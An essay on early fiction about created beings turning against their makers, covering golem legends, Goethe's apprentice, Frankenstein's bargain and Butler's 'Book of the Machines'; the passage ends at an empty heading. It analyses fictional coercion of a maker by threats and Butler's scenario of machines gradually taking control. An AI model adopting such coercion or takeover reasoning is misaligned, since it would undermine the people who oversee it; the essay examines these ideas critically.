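# How Early Robot Fiction Asked Whether a Machine Could Turn Against Its Makers

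## What the question is, and how older stories answered it

Stories about artificial beings that harm the people who made them are far older than the computer. The best-known modern ones begin with *Frankenstein* (1818), Mary Shelley's novel about a student who builds a living creature and abandons it. In *R.U.R.* (1920), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, manufactured workers revolt. By the late 1960s, the artificial being was often a computer that controlled weapons or a spacecraft. All of these are created beings, whether they are made of flesh, clockwork or circuits.

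The question behind this fiction is whether a created being could come to want something its maker does not want, and act on it. This is narrower than asking whether machines are dangerous, since a boiler can kill the man who built it without having any reason to. Writers have often blurred the difference because a machine that resents its maker makes a better villain than one that malfunctions.

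### Four ways a creation can harm its maker

Older tales contain four explanations of the harm, three of which appear in versions of the golem legend. In Jewish tradition, a golem is a clay figure that a learned man brings to life with holy words or letters.

A creation can obey its owner to the end and still kill him by breaking down. The folklorist Jakob Grimm published a brief report on golems in 1808, which *How the Golem Came to Prague* (Dekel and Gurley, 2013) places near the start of the legend's modern spread. Grimm's golems do housework and grow larger every day, until their frightened owners rub out one letter on the forehead, which turns the Hebrew word for "truth" into the word for "dead". One owner waited until he could no longer reach the forehead. He ordered the golem to pull off his boots and rubbed out the letter as it bent down, but the clay fell on him and its weight killed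 him.

A creation can do harm by pursuing exactly the aim its maker gave it, if it carries that aim too far. In *The Golem of Prague*, a modern retelling from the Atlanta Jewish Times, the rabbi's golem brings water to the kitchen on request and keeps bringing it until the kitchen floods and someone orders it to stop.

A servant can obey someone other than its master. In Goethe's *Der Zauberlehrling* ("The Sorcerer's Apprentice", 1797), a pupil uses his master's words for commanding spirits, and the master comes home to a flooded house.

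Or it can have an agenda of its own, an aim it pursues for itself that its maker neither gave it nor wants. In the earliest known version of the Prague legend, which Joseph Seligmann Kohn printed in *Der jüdische Gil Blas* (1834), the golem concludes one evening that its service is over.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better workmanship prevents a breakdown. A more careful order, or a reliable way to stop, deals with an aim carried too far, and a lock on the spell book keeps out the apprentice. None of these helps against a creation that understands its orders and prefers something else. A rough test for these stories is whether maker and creation would still be in conflict if everything worked, the maker worded the order well and nobody else could give one. If they would, the creation has an agenda of its own. Most tales don't give a clear result because they mix the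 causes.

### The golem of Prague

Kohn's novel is a picaresque about Jewish life in Prague, and the golem appears in a long footnote on the city's Old-New Synagogue. Rabbi Judah Loew has made a servant of clay. Every evening he puts a talisman in its mouth, a paper with the name of God, and the Sabbath requires a different paper from the weekdays. One Friday he forgets to change the paper before leaving for prayers. At dusk the congregation begins the psalm that brings in the Sabbath, and the golem "believed that his master's forgetfulness had relieved him of all subservience". It makes such an uproar that the building shakes. The rabbi shouts to the worshippers to stop singing. Because the Sabbath does not arrive until the psalm ends, the pause gives him time to run home, fetch the right paper and put it in the golem's mouth. The golem recognises its master's superior strength and comes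 to its senses.

Many later tellings describe little more than a breakdown, in which the owner forgets to change a part and the golem runs wild. *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (Barthelmess and Furbach, 2014) summarises a common version in which the rabbi forgets to switch the golem off for the Sabbath, it becomes a monster and he has to destroy it. Kohn's version also gives the golem a belief. *The real new earliest known source in print for the Golem* (2011), a post on the history blog On the Main Line, interprets this as a belief about rights: on the Sabbath the golem has the day off like anyone else, and so owes its master no obedience. That is a fair reading, since biblical law extends the Sabbath rest to servants. The golem wants to be free of hard service and thinks the law has freed it.

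This counts as an agenda of its own, though a thin one. The golem has no plan for its freedom beyond making noise, and it gives in at the first show of force. It never explains itself, so readers have only the narrator's word for what it believed. Without that clause, the story of the shaking walls would describe a maintenance accident. Kohn offers some corroboration, saying that the synagogue still recites the psalm twice on Friday evenings, with a pause of a quarter of an hour, in memory of the event. A custom that a visitor could go and hear lends the story weight, but it isn't evidence of the golem's state of mind.

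The legend is also much younger than its setting. Rabbi Loew, whom Jewish tradition calls the Maharal, lived from about 1525 to 1609, and Kohn's footnote appeared 225 years after his death. Leiman (2002), in *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London*, found no sign of a golem in the rabbi's own extensive writings, in his epitaph or in any Hebrew book of the next two centuries. One silence is especially telling. Yedidia Weil, a Talmudist who was born in Prague and died in 1805, listed the famous golems he knew of and left Rabbi Loew's out. Leiman supposes that people told the story aloud from perhaps the later eighteenth century, and he puts its first printing in 1837. The earlier date now looks secure. Dekel and Gurley (2025), in *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose*, trace the legend to Kohn's novel of 1834, and On the Main Line turned up a review of the book from September of that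 year. (The reviewer passes over the golem, which is hardly surprising for a footnote.)

The best-known golem, the guardian of a persecuted community, is later still. In 1909 Yudl Rosenberg, a rabbi in Warsaw, published a book in which Rabbi Loew makes the golem to protect the Jews of Prague from the blood libel, the false charge that Jews murdered Christians for their blood. Rosenberg passed it off as an eyewitness account by Rabbi Loew's son-in-law. His foreword, which Posen Library's *The Golem* reprints, presents the book as a treasure that had lain in a library for three hundred years. Leiman calls it a literary hoax, noting that Rosenberg has Rudolf II reigning as emperor in 1573, three years too early, and includes a Cardinal Johann Sylvester who never held office in Prague or, it seems, anywhere else. Before 1909, according to Leviant's *Golem Revival* (2008), the golem of the tales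 did domestic work such as fetching water and chopping wood. This oversimplifies slightly, given the uproar in Kohn, but it is right about the golem's job.

So the familiar story combines a rampage from 1834 with a mission from 1909. Medieval sources contain neither. An encyclopedia entry in the Jewish Virtual Library describes golem-making among the pietists of twelfth- and thirteenth-century Germany as a mystical ritual, and in a still earlier legend the sages create living beings for purely contemplative reasons. Nobody in these accounts needs a servant, so the created beings have no service to rebel against. Shelley's *Frankenstein* came out sixteen years before Kohn's novel, so the Prague golem cannot be its ancient model, though popular histories sometimes say it is.

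### The sorcerer's apprentice

Goethe's broom does at least as much damage as Kohn's golem, though it has no aims of its own. While the old sorcerer is out, his apprentice, who has watched him work, tells a broomstick to stand on two legs, grow a head and fetch water for a bath. It runs quickly to the river and back, filling the tub and then every basin in the house. The apprentice orders it to stop, then realizes he has forgotten the word that turns it back into a broom. He splits it in two with a hatchet, but both halves stand up and carry water. The master returns, sends the brooms to their corner with a few words and says that only he may call them out as spirits.

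This poem contains two of the four causes. The creation takes orders from someone other than the sorcerer, whose spell it is, and it carries a given aim too far. The apprentice wanted a full bath, but he ordered it to carry water, a task with no natural end. The sorcerer evidently uses the same spell without trouble because he knows how to end it.

The apprentice, by contrast, accuses the broom of malice as the water rises (*Tücke* in the German; Richard Stokes translates the line as "Oh, the spiteful brute!"). He is frightened by its face and its look, calls it a creature from hell and complains that it refuses to listen. But he gave it the head himself a few stanzas earlier, and the broom only fetches water. It does not hit back when he attacks it with the hatchet. Goethe never shows it doing anything that a merely obedient broom would not do.

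Readers of the poem can easily make the same mistake, because the apprentice speaks every line until the sorcerer's last few and no narrator corrects his panicked account of the flood. But the poem clearly shows the evidence against the motive he asserts, whereas readers have no way to check the motive that Kohn's narrator asserts. The mathematician Norbert Wiener later used such tales to warn about automatic machines, and his interest was in the literal obedience they depict.

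### What changes when the creation can speak

Neither the broom nor the golem speaks, and for golems silence is close to a rule. In a story from the Talmud, a rabbi speaks to a man a colleague has created, gets no answer and tells the creature to return to its dust. Sefaria's *What is a Golem?* quotes a prayer book of 1560 in which Rabbi Naftali Zvi Herz links speech with intelligence and says that people may know how to make a new creature, but only God can make it talk.

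A creation that can speak can openly refuse an order, rather than just fail to stop. The apprentice shouts at the broom and cannot tell whether it hears him. A creation that answers "I heard you, and I will not" removes that doubt. It can also give reasons, good or bad. If a servant says that its master promised it rest, the reader has to consider whether the promise was made and judge between the two. The rabbi in Kohn's footnote never has to answer such a claim. His golem may well have a case under Sabbath law, but it cannot argue it, and he changes the paper in its mouth.

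Letting a creation speak also complicates the evidence about its motives. If it is mute, others have to guess why it acts. If it talks, it can explain itself, but it can also lie or be wrong, and the author may have written the speech to win the reader over. An eloquent complaint shows that a creature has an aim of its own more vividly than the damage it does, but may still leave open how the creature came by that aim.

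Reason alone does not lead to rebellion either. In the eighteenth book of the *Iliad*, the smith-god Hephaestus has golden handmaids with sense, reason, voice and strength, and they do the work he gives them. Barthelmess and Furbach cite this passage, along with eighteenth-century clockwork figures that wrote or played music, and find no hint that the makers of any of these creations feared them. Their examples are few, and a god's servants are a special case, but Homer could imagine an intelligent artificial servant without imagining a conflict. A writer who wants the conflict has to add a cause, such as an injury, a rival desire or a badly chosen order.

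### The word "robot"

Created beings have usually been cast as servants. Josef Čapek, who had supplied the word "robot", surveyed homunculi, golems and automata (machines that move by themselves through a fixed mechanism) in the mock-scholarly *Artificial Man* (1924). He observed that people had always wanted artificial humans for servitude, and joked that the subject was therefore tied to the question of employment.

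His brother Karel told the story in the Czech newspaper *Lidové noviny* on 24 December 1933, in a column that Blackbird's *Inventing Roboti* (2022) gives in English. Karel had an idea for a play and hurried to tell Josef, a painter, who was working on a canvas with a brush between his teeth. Karel said he did not know what to call his artificial workers. He had thought of *Laboři*, from the Latin for labour, but it seemed "a bit literal". "Then call them Roboti," Josef muttered, and went on painting.

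The Czech noun *robota* means forced labour. Brno Region's *All the best robot* explains that it recalls the unpaid work commoners owed to aristocrats under feudalism, and Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (2002) defines a *robotnik* as a peasant or serf. The word "robot" therefore describes a position in society rather than a material. Čapek's robots are artificial workers made of synthetic living matter, and the word came to mean a metal machine only later. "Robot" largely replaced "automaton", which describes how a thing moves. To a Czech reader, the newer word indicates whom the thing works for and on what terms, and so hints at a grievance.

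### The works and the two questions

Between 1818 and 1968 the main works are these:

- 1818: Mary Shelley, *Frankenstein*
- 1855: Herman Melville, "The Bell-Tower"
- 1863 and 1872: Samuel Butler, "Darwin among the Machines" and *Erewhon*
- 1899: Ambrose Bierce, "Moxon's Master"
- 1920: Karel Čapek, *R.U.R.*
- 1939: Eando Binder, "I, Robot", the first of the Adam Link stories
- 1940–1950: Isaac Asimov, the robot stories that he collected as *I, Robot*
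- 1947: Jack Williamson, "With Folded Hands"
- 1966: D. F. Jones, *Colossus*
- 1967: Harlan Ellison, "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", with the computer AM
- 1968: Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, with the computer HAL

Two questions apply to each of these stories. The first is where the conflict comes from: a breakdown, an assigned aim carried too far, another person's orders, or the creation's own agenda. The second is what makes the reader believe it. This is usually a narrative device, such as the apprentice's panicked monologue or Rosenberg's three-hundred-year-old manuscript.

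## Frankenstein (1818): a creature turned hostile by rejection

In Shelley's *Frankenstein; Or, The Modern Prometheus*, Victor Frankenstein, a student from Geneva, gives his creature no work to do, unlike the makers in the tales of golems and brooms. He wants to conquer death, and he imagines that a new species will bless him as its creator and that he will have as strong a claim to its gratitude as any father has to his child's. The creature has no order to carry too far, nobody else commands it, and its body works better than a human one. When it turns on Victor, it is pursuing its own goals, and it spends six chapters explaining how it came to have them.

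### From the first waking to the first murder

Victor Frankenstein abandons his creature as soon as it comes to life. He has worked for nearly two years and chosen its features for their beauty, but when its eyes open, he leaves the room in disgust. That night he wakes to find the creature holding up his bed curtain. It mutters, grins and stretches out a hand, "seemingly to detain me", and he flees to the courtyard. A newborn also makes noises and reaches for people, but Victor, like Goethe's apprentice, sees malice where the behaviour he describes shows none. When he finds his rooms empty the next morning, he claps his hands for joy.

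The creature, by its own account, understood nothing of this. It wandered into the forest in some of Victor's clothes, cold and hungry, and sat down and wept. A shepherd shrieked and ran at the sight of it, and villagers drove it off with stones. It hid in a hovel built against the cottage where a blind old man named De Lacey lived with his grown children, Felix and Agatha. A French court had taken their fortune and banished them because Felix had helped a wrongly condemned man escape.

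The creature watches this family through a chink in the wall for most of a year. At first it steals their food, but it switches to berries and nuts when it notices that the two younger ones go hungry so that their father can eat. At night it gathers their firewood and clears snow from their path. It picks up their language by listening, and learns faster once Felix begins to teach French to Safie, the woman he loves. Felix's textbook is Volney's *Ruins of Empires*, a survey of the rise and fall of nations. For a long time the creature cannot understand why one man would murder another. It also learns that people value high birth and money, and that it has neither.

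In August the creature finds three books in the wood and reads them all as true history. It learns gloom from Goethe's novel about the suicidal Werther. Plutarch's *Lives* leads it to admire peaceful lawgivers more than conquerors, though it adds that it might have felt otherwise if a young soldier, eager for glory, had introduced it to humanity. By its own account, then, its virtue depends on which family it happened to overhear. It compares itself with two figures in Milton's *Paradise Lost*. Adam had no kin either, but his maker looked after him. Satan seems the closer match whenever the cottagers' happiness fills the creature with envy. The creature also finds Victor's laboratory journal in the pocket of the clothes it took. The journal describes the creature's body in detail and with horror.

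The creature resents its lot before anyone in the cottage has touched it, but it still hopes the family will accept it. Because the old man is blind, the creature waits until he is alone and asks to rest by the fire. The conversation goes well until the others come home. Felix tears the creature from his father's knees and beats it with a stick. The creature says it could have torn Felix limb from limb but held back. That night it declares war on the human species. By the next day it thinks it was hasty, and it plans to go back and win over the old man. It burns the cottage only after it learns that the family has left for good.

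On the way to Geneva, the creature pulls a drowning girl out of a river, and the man with her shoots it. Near the city it meets a boy and, hoping that a child so young will have no prejudice against ugliness, decides to seize him and raise him as a friend. The boy, Victor's youngest brother William, struggles and says that his father is M. Frankenstein. The creature strangles him and exults that it, too, can create desolation. It then plants a portrait William was wearing on Justine Moritz, a servant of the family, and a court convicts her and has her executed.

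The creature later tells Victor, "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend." The order of events mostly supports this, since every hostile act follows an injury and the first comes only after several. But misery cannot be the whole cause. The De Laceys lost their fortune and their country to an unjust sentence, and Justine grew up with a mother who could not endure her, yet none of them becomes violent. They had people who cared for them and the creature had no one, so its claim is more plausible if the misery it means is complete solitude. Solitude still does not explain its choice of victims. The creature kills William on learning that he is a Frankenstein, because it knows the death will hurt Victor, and framing Justine takes calm planning.

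### The bargain

Nearly two months after Justine's execution, the creature confronts Victor on a glacier above Chamonix, tells him its story and demands that he make it a mate.

1. The creature was benevolent until misery made it malicious.
2. It is miserable because it is alone, and it is alone because its looks repel every human being.
3. A female of the same kind, with the same defects, would not recoil from it.
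4. Her company would therefore end the misery, and the malice would end too.
5. The pair would leave Europe for the wilds of South America, live on acorns and berries and never go near people again.
6. Only Victor can make her, and a maker owes his creature a chance of happiness.

A threat comes with it: if Victor refuses, the creature will destroy the people he has left.

The first four steps predict what would stop the killing. The sixth asserts a right that would hold even if the prediction failed, since Victor could owe his creature something and still have reason to fear it. The threat gives him a motive to comply whether or not the rest is true, but it also makes the promise of future mildness harder to believe. At first, the claim of right moves Victor. Crossing the ice, he feels for the first time "what the duties of a creator towards his creature were", and thinks that he should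 make it happy before complaining of its wickedness.

The fifth step is weaker than the creature makes it sound. An editor's note on the passage *I will go . . . America* compares the plan to Botany Bay, the penal colony that Britain founded in Australia in 1788 to get rid of its convicts. Readers in 1818 would have known the example, but it hardly helps the creature's case, because those exiles became the start of a large population. South America was also already inhabited. The creature knows that people lived in the Americas before Columbus, because it wept with Safie over their fate while Felix read from Volney. Victor objects that a being that longs so much for human sympathy will come back to look for it, meet the same hatred, and then have a companion to help it destroy. The creature replies that one affectionate companion would satisfy it and swears to stay away, and Victor agrees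 to its request.

### Why Victor destroys the female

Victor Frankenstein builds the second creature in a hut on one of the most remote Orkney islands. One evening, with the work well advanced, he considers the consequences and finds four reasons to stop.

Victor fears that the female creature he is making may turn out far worse than her mate and enjoy murder for its own sake. His only basis for this is that he doesn't know what her character will be, just as he didn't know the first creature's. That creature is the only precedent, and if its story is true, it was harmless for more than a year and became dangerous after people treated it badly. This suggests bringing her up carefully, which Victor doesn't consider. But he has no obligation to believe the story, and a mistake about such a strong being would be hard to undo. His fear justifies caution but doesn't make her malice likely, and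 it was just as good a reason to refuse when the creature asked him for a mate on the glacier.

The best of Victor's four reasons for not making the creature a companion is that she would have promised nothing. The creature has sworn to leave Europe, but she would be able to think for herself and might reject an agreement made before she existed. She would be made to keep the creature company in exile, but she might well have aims of her own. Victor treats this purely as a danger to humanity. Neither he nor the creature asks whether it would be fair to her to bring her to life with a husband and a place of exile already chosen, although the creature has complained at length about being given a life it never asked for.

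Victor fears that the creature and its mate might hate each other. The creature already loathes its own reflection and might loathe the same deformity in her, while she might prefer the beauty of men and leave. It would then be alone again, and angrier for having been deserted. This is quite possible, since the creature learned its idea of beauty from the cottagers. But Victor is accepting the creature's theory that desertion makes it violent, and refusing to make the mate amounts to deserting it a second time. Refusal is therefore certain to leave Europe with one furious outcast, though a failed match might leave it with two.

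Victor fears that the creature and his mate would have children, and that "a race of devils" would threaten the human species. In calling them devils, he assumes that the children would inherit their father's malice. But the creature blames his malice on rejection, and by his account the children would inherit only his build and, unlike him, would have parents. Victor could also presumably make a female who cannot bear children, since he is choosing the parts himself, but he never considers this. Even without malice, the creature's descendants could be dangerous. He is stronger and more agile than a man, endures greater heat and cold, and lives on coarser food, and a people with those advantages could displace humans in a quarrel over land. While building the first creature, Victor looked forward to founding a species that would bless him, and only his opinion of the creature has changed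 since then.

The sight of the creature's face, more than any of these thoughts, prompts Victor to act. He looks up, sees the creature grinning at the window, finds malice and treachery in its face, and tears the female to pieces in front of it. He had reacted to its face in much the same way on the first night in Ingolstadt.

Victor promised to make the creature a mate partly to protect his family and friends, and breaking that promise clearly contributes to the deaths that follow. The creature kills Victor's friend Henry Clerval, then strangles his bride, Elizabeth, on their wedding night, and Victor's father dies of grief. The creature later says that it had begun to pity Victor after Clerval's death, until it learned that he was to marry and enjoy the happiness he had denied it. The broken promise does not cause the earlier deaths of William and Justine. Victor broke it to prevent a rival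 species from ruining humankind, and no such ruin occurs.

As he lies dying, Frankenstein defends his refusal to make the creature a mate. He admits that he had a duty to make the creature happy, but says he had a greater one to his fellow human beings because more happiness and misery were at stake. This reasoning is respectable if the danger was real, but he has shown only that it was conceivable. He also assumes that he had to either make the mate or do nothing for the creature. He could have refused on the glacier, offered the creature his own company, or gone back to it with his doubts instead of acting on them in a rage.

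The later murders don't show whether the creature was sincere. It had said that it would kill if Victor refused to make it a companion and live in peace if he agreed. Because he refused, its promise of peace was never tested. A creature that meant to go on killing in any case would have behaved the same way after the refusal.

### Three narrators

Almost everything above comes from the creature's own account, which reaches the reader through two other narrators. Robert Walton, an explorer whose ship is stuck in the Arctic ice, takes Victor on board and writes down Victor's story each night in letters to his sister in England. Within that story, Victor repeats what the creature told him on the mountain, including the history of the De Laceys.

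Both men who pass on the creature's speech are biased. Walton, who has complained to his sister that he has no friend, loves Victor like a brother within days of rescuing him and calls him a "divine wanderer". Victor hates the creature, and he corrects Walton's notes, chiefly to make his conversations with the creature livelier. Some of the creature's eloquence may therefore be Victor's work. Victor also has a motive to add to it, since he once agreed to the creature's bargain and looks less foolish if the creature was hard to resist.

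But Victor's retelling of the creature's story also works in the creature's favour. Readers tend to believe a hostile witness who reports something that helps the other side, and Victor reports the creature's gifts of firewood, its restraint when Felix beats it and his own failure of duty towards it. He would surely have left these out if he were inventing freely. Walton later meets the creature beside Victor's corpse and is briefly moved by its words, although Victor has warned him not to trust them. It speaks much as it does in Victor's version, with more remorse, and this meeting is the only check on its voice that does not come through Victor.

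Shelley supplies other corroboration for the creature's story. Walton and his crew saw a gigantic figure drive a sledge across the ice before they met Victor, and the creature has copies of Safie's letters, which it says will "prove the truth of my tale". This evidence establishes that the creature and Safie exist, but it can't show that the creature was ever benevolent. The creature helped the cottagers in secret, which makes its good deeds more impressive if they happened, but also impossible to confirm. Its account isn't perfectly consistent, either. It describes feeling "rage and revenge" on the night of the beating, then says that revenge and hatred filled it "for the first time" when the family moved out. It might have confused the two days because it was unhappy, or it might have chosen the later date to seem more patient.

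In *Frankenstein*, the creature explains its reasons at length, whereas the footnote about the golem offered only one narrator's guess at what a mute servant believed. Readers can test the creature's reasons against one another but cannot see what lies behind them. Its change of character is therefore easy to follow, but its good faith remains uncertain.

### What Shelley changed in 1831

Shelley revised the book for a new edition in 1831, and the changes affect how much blame falls on Victor. Mellor (1988), in *Revising Frankenstein*, argues that the Victor of 1818 has real choices and could have given up the experiment, cared for the creature or protected Elizabeth. In 1831, according to Mellor, he is the pawn of forces he neither knows nor controls. He says that "Destiny was too potent", attributes his return to chemistry to chance or an "Angel of Destruction", and describes the deaths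 of William and Justine as the work of inexorable fate. In Mellor's view, his failure to love his creature no longer counts among his sins, and his only error is deciding to make the creature.

Victor even speaks of having given the creature the mockery of a soul "still more monstrous" than its body. If that were literally true, the creature would be wrong to claim that misery made it a fiend, because its soul would have been monstrous from the start. Relieving its misery with a companion would not remove the cause of its malice.

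Mellor anticipates the objection that a guilty man like Victor would naturally blame fate, and answers that Elizabeth and Justine now talk the same way, so the fatalism must be Shelley's. Their lines are weak evidence. Elizabeth writes that immutable laws govern the mountains and her contented home, and Justine speaks of submitting to the will of heaven, which is ordinary piety in a woman about to die. Victor also relays both women's words to the reader. Mellor quotes a more persuasive letter from 1827, in which Shelley, by then a widow who had also lost children, says she feels "the power of Destiny" pressing on her more every day.

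The contrast between the two editions is still one of degree. The Victor of 1818 already speaks of a "fatal impulse" and tells Walton that nothing can alter his destiny. He also blames his upbringing because his father once carelessly dismissed a book of alchemy as trash without explaining why it was wrong, though Victor gave his own creature no upbringing at all. In 1831 Shelley kept the complaint but softened it, cutting Victor's remark that instructors "utterly neglect" their chances to direct pupils to useful knowledge. She also made Victor look worse by adding a passage about how conscious his parents were of "what they owed towards the being to which they had given life".

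Marymount University's annotated edition of Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* notes that the first title page carried Adam's protest from *Paradise Lost*, "Did I request thee, Maker, from my clay / To mould me man?", and that the 1831 edition dropped it. Readers of the first edition therefore saw a created being's complaint before they met Frankenstein. The 1831 edition also merged the three volumes into one run of chapters, which the editors say obscures the separation between the narrators.

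### Making it or deserting it

The two editions give some support to the two main readings of the novel, in which Victor's fault is either making the creature or leaving it.

The theatre helped to spread the reading of *Frankenstein* as a warning against making such a creature. Richard Brinsley Peake's melodrama *Presumption; or, the Fate of Frankenstein* opened in London in 1823, and Grande, in *Reading Frankenstein in 1818*, calls it the forerunner of countless stage and screen adaptations. Peake condemns the experiment in his title, and his creature is mute, so the audience never hears its case against its maker. Isaac Asimov later named the fear that a created being will turn on its creator the Frankenstein complex, and people who invoke Frankenstein in politics usually mean to warn against making something. Critics have a subtler version of this reading. Mellor, in a later essay for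 a Cambridge companion to Shelley, describes the book from a feminist perspective as one about "what happens when a man tries to procreate without a woman". On this view, the trouble starts when Victor takes over birth, alone and in secret, in his workshop.

Mellor's account of the 1818 text supports the second reading, because it treats Victor's failure to love and take responsibility for his creature as part of his crime. The creature thinks so too, since whenever it says that Victor should not have made it, it also says how he treated it afterwards. Victor partly agrees when he talks about a creator's duties.

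The 1818 text fits the second reading better, but the two faults are hard to separate. Victor planned a creature of normal size, then made it about eight feet tall because small parts slowed him down. He saw that it was ugly before it was finished, and he went on. Its size and face led villagers to throw stones at it and Felix, a generous man, to hit it with a stick. If Victor had stayed and been kind, the creature would have had one friend, and perhaps that would have been enough. But it would still have met horror nearly everywhere else because of how he had built it.

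### A creature of flesh

Histories of robot fiction often begin with this novel, although it contains no robot. Victor takes bones from charnel houses and other materials from the dissecting room and the slaughterhouse. The result eats, feels the cold, weeps and bleeds. (The only machinery of the mind in the book belongs to a human being. In 1831, as Mellor notes, Victor says that a professor's lecture touched "the various keys" that formed "the mechanism of my being".)

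The creature's need for affection limits what the story can show about machines. Shelley's preface of 1818 claims no scientific truth for the creature's origin, but it does say that she has tried to preserve "the truth of the elementary principles of human nature". Her explanation of the conflict depends on one of those principles, that people need affection and turn bitter without it. The creature has that need because it is human in everything but its origin and its looks. A clockwork figure would not have it, so a writer who wants to give a machine the same grievance has to explain why it needs company. Victor Frankenstein's fear of a race of devils also depends on the creature being able to breed.

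Victor would face the same problem in the Orkneys if he were building a machine. He is about to bring to life a being stronger than himself. He can't tell what it will want, and no promise made on its behalf will bind it. The first creature is the only one he could ask, and it has every reason to reassure him.

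## Samuel Butler's machines (1863–1872): takeover without hatred

Shelley's creature turns on its maker because it needs affection and gets none. Samuel Butler, an English writer who farmed sheep in New Zealand for almost five years, imagined machines that have no such need but still end up in charge. He read Darwin's *Origin of Species* soon after it appeared in 1859 and wondered what would happen if machines evolved as animals do. He gave one answer in an 1863 newspaper letter and expanded it in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), and both times he also published a reply to his own argument.

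### The letter of 1863

Butler published *Darwin among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch daily, on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius. He compares the lever with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the time, and proposes treating machines as a new kingdom of life beside plants and animals. In his scheme, machines have species and ancestors, and some will die out. The pocket watch is a small descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day make clocks extinct. Machines even have useless organs, and his example, in a footnote, is the little knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe, the remnant of a broad foot that once kept a hot pipe from marking the table.

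In Butler's account, people are breeding their own successors by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves, which will do for machines what intellect did for humans. He writes that these successors will have "no evil passions, no jealousy, no avarice" and the calm of "a spirit that knows no wants". They will keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, and will treat them well because machines need people to feed, mend and breed them. Yet he ends by demanding "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. Anyone who objects that this is impossible, he says, only proves that our servitude has begun.

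That ending treats a practical objection as evidence for the claim. It also fits badly with the rest of the letter, because someone who has just learned that life under the machines will be comfortable has no obvious reason to fight them.

### The argument of the "Book of the Machines"

The narrator of *Erewhon*, a young sheep farmer, crosses a mountain range and finds a country that punishes illness and treats crime as a disease. Its people receive him kindly, but his watch horrifies them. He eventually learns why. Long ago a philosopher persuaded the Erewhonians that machines would supplant them, and they went back to roughly the technology of the late Middle Ages. Three chapters of the novel consist largely of the narrator's translation of the philosopher's treatise. Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, separates eight lines of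 argument in it, some of which contradict one another. The parts that matter for the takeover fit together like this:

1. Consciousness has already arisen once from matter that had none. An observer who saw the earth as a hot, cooling ball would have called it impossible. So the fact that machines have little consciousness now is no guarantee for the future.
2. Machines change far faster than animals or plants. The most advanced are creatures of "the last five minutes", and the world may last another twenty million years.
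3. People do the selecting. They keep the machines that serve them best and spend enormous effort on better ones, because it pays.
4. A machine can reproduce through another species. Red clover needs the bumblebee to fertilise it, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. Machines likewise make the parts of other machines, with people in the role of the bee. (In *R.U.R.*, robots do most of this work themselves.)
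5. Every improvement makes people more dependent. Steam has let the population grow, and without machines, the philosopher says, humans would be extinct in six weeks.
6. Eventually people cannot stop, and the machines have the upper hand. The change is so gradual that it never shocks anyone's pride, and no "clashing of desires" ever starts a fight.

This sequence does not require hatred. A spinning machine that feels nothing can sell well and lead to a better model, and a whole town can come to depend on it. The takeover therefore does not require step 1, in which machines become conscious. Butler had reached the same conclusion in 1863 without arguing for it. Step 1 affects only whether our replacements will have minds.

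Atmore thinks that the argument from consciousness commits the Erewhonians to denying that nature works the same way at all times. That seems too harsh, because Butler's imaginary observer knows no physical science and could fail to foresee something that fixed laws bring about. But the argument shows only that machine consciousness is possible, and the philosopher wants his country to break its machines because of it. Victor Frankenstein reasoned in much the same way about the possible malice of a female creature he had not finished making.

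The philosopher often talks as if machines had feelings. He says they serve people only if people serve them, and that a neglected engine turns churlish or destroys itself and everything it can reach. He is describing the effects of poor maintenance as if they showed feelings, much as the sorcerer's apprentice did when he called his broom spiteful.

Unlike taking control, treating people well requires a motive. Butler argues in 1863 that machines will be kind to people because they depend on human beings. But a machine with no wants does not want to survive, so it has no reason to look after the people who maintain it. If the machines feel nothing, people are just as likely to lose control of them, but Butler's reason for expecting kindness no longer holds.

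### What buyers select for

In the letter, Butler says that "subservience to the use of man" takes the place of natural selection among machines. That ought to have reassured him. Farmers who select for wool get woolly sheep, as he knew from his own flock, and buyers who select for service should get serviceable machines. Nobody else would buy a loom that had worked against its owner. Selection by buyers therefore gives a machine no interest of its own. It can make machines numerous, as farming has made sheep numerous, without either having planned it.

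The argument survives in a weaker form. A buyer judges a machine by what it does for him, but a machine that profits one mill owner may harm his neighbours, or everybody in the long run. An owner who refuses the better engine may lose his trade to one who accepts it. So people can breed machines that serve each buyer and still become dependent on them in a way that nobody chose. Human rivalry drives this process, and the machines only have to be useful.

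Selection would favour a machine's own persistence if machines could copy themselves and find their own fuel. Taylor and Dorin (2018) report in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* that the economist Alfred Marshall described this case around 1867, in a paper for a Cambridge debating society. His imaginary machine makes others like itself, with small accidental differences, and those that supply themselves best with fuel run longest, without any buyer choosing among them. Butler comes close to this idea in 1863. He says that machines depend on people until their reproductive organs develop, and that people may well give them such organs because it suits them. But he puts this in the remote future and does not say that the kind of selection would then change. He knew the difference, because his footnote on the pipe contrasts prompt but fallible human selection with slow, sure natural selection.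 Atmore counts Darwin's blurring of the two among the targets of Butler's satire, so the omission may be deliberate.

### Dependence without a master

The philosopher's argument about dependence is stronger. He warns that suddenly giving up steam would be like doubling the population without any more food. But people can depend on things that have no aims, such as air and rain. Dependence means only that they would be harmed if those things failed. E. M. Forster, who acknowledged Butler's influence, imagined this kind of dependence in "The Machine Stops" (1909). As Taylor and Dorin summarise the story, people live underground while a global Machine meets all their bodily needs, and catastrophe follows when its repair system breaks down.

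Butler relies on the word "servant" to get from dependence to rule. His philosopher says the stoker is a cook for his engine, and the colliers, coal merchants and ships that carry coal make up an army of servants. But a stoker shovels coal because a railway company pays him. The philosopher partly admits this in a passage on free will. In Atmore's summary of it, the engine driver stops the train because the signalman tells him to, and because the company pays him if he stops when he should and sacks him if he doesn't. The driver therefore serves the company, which owns the engine.

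Butler's machines therefore have no aims of their own. If they all worked and nobody misused them, maker and machine would have no conflicting desires. The closest match among the older causes is a given aim carried too far, but the apprentice caused his flood with a single bad order, while the takeover in Butler results from the combined effect of millions of buyers' sensible orders.

### Machines as extra limbs

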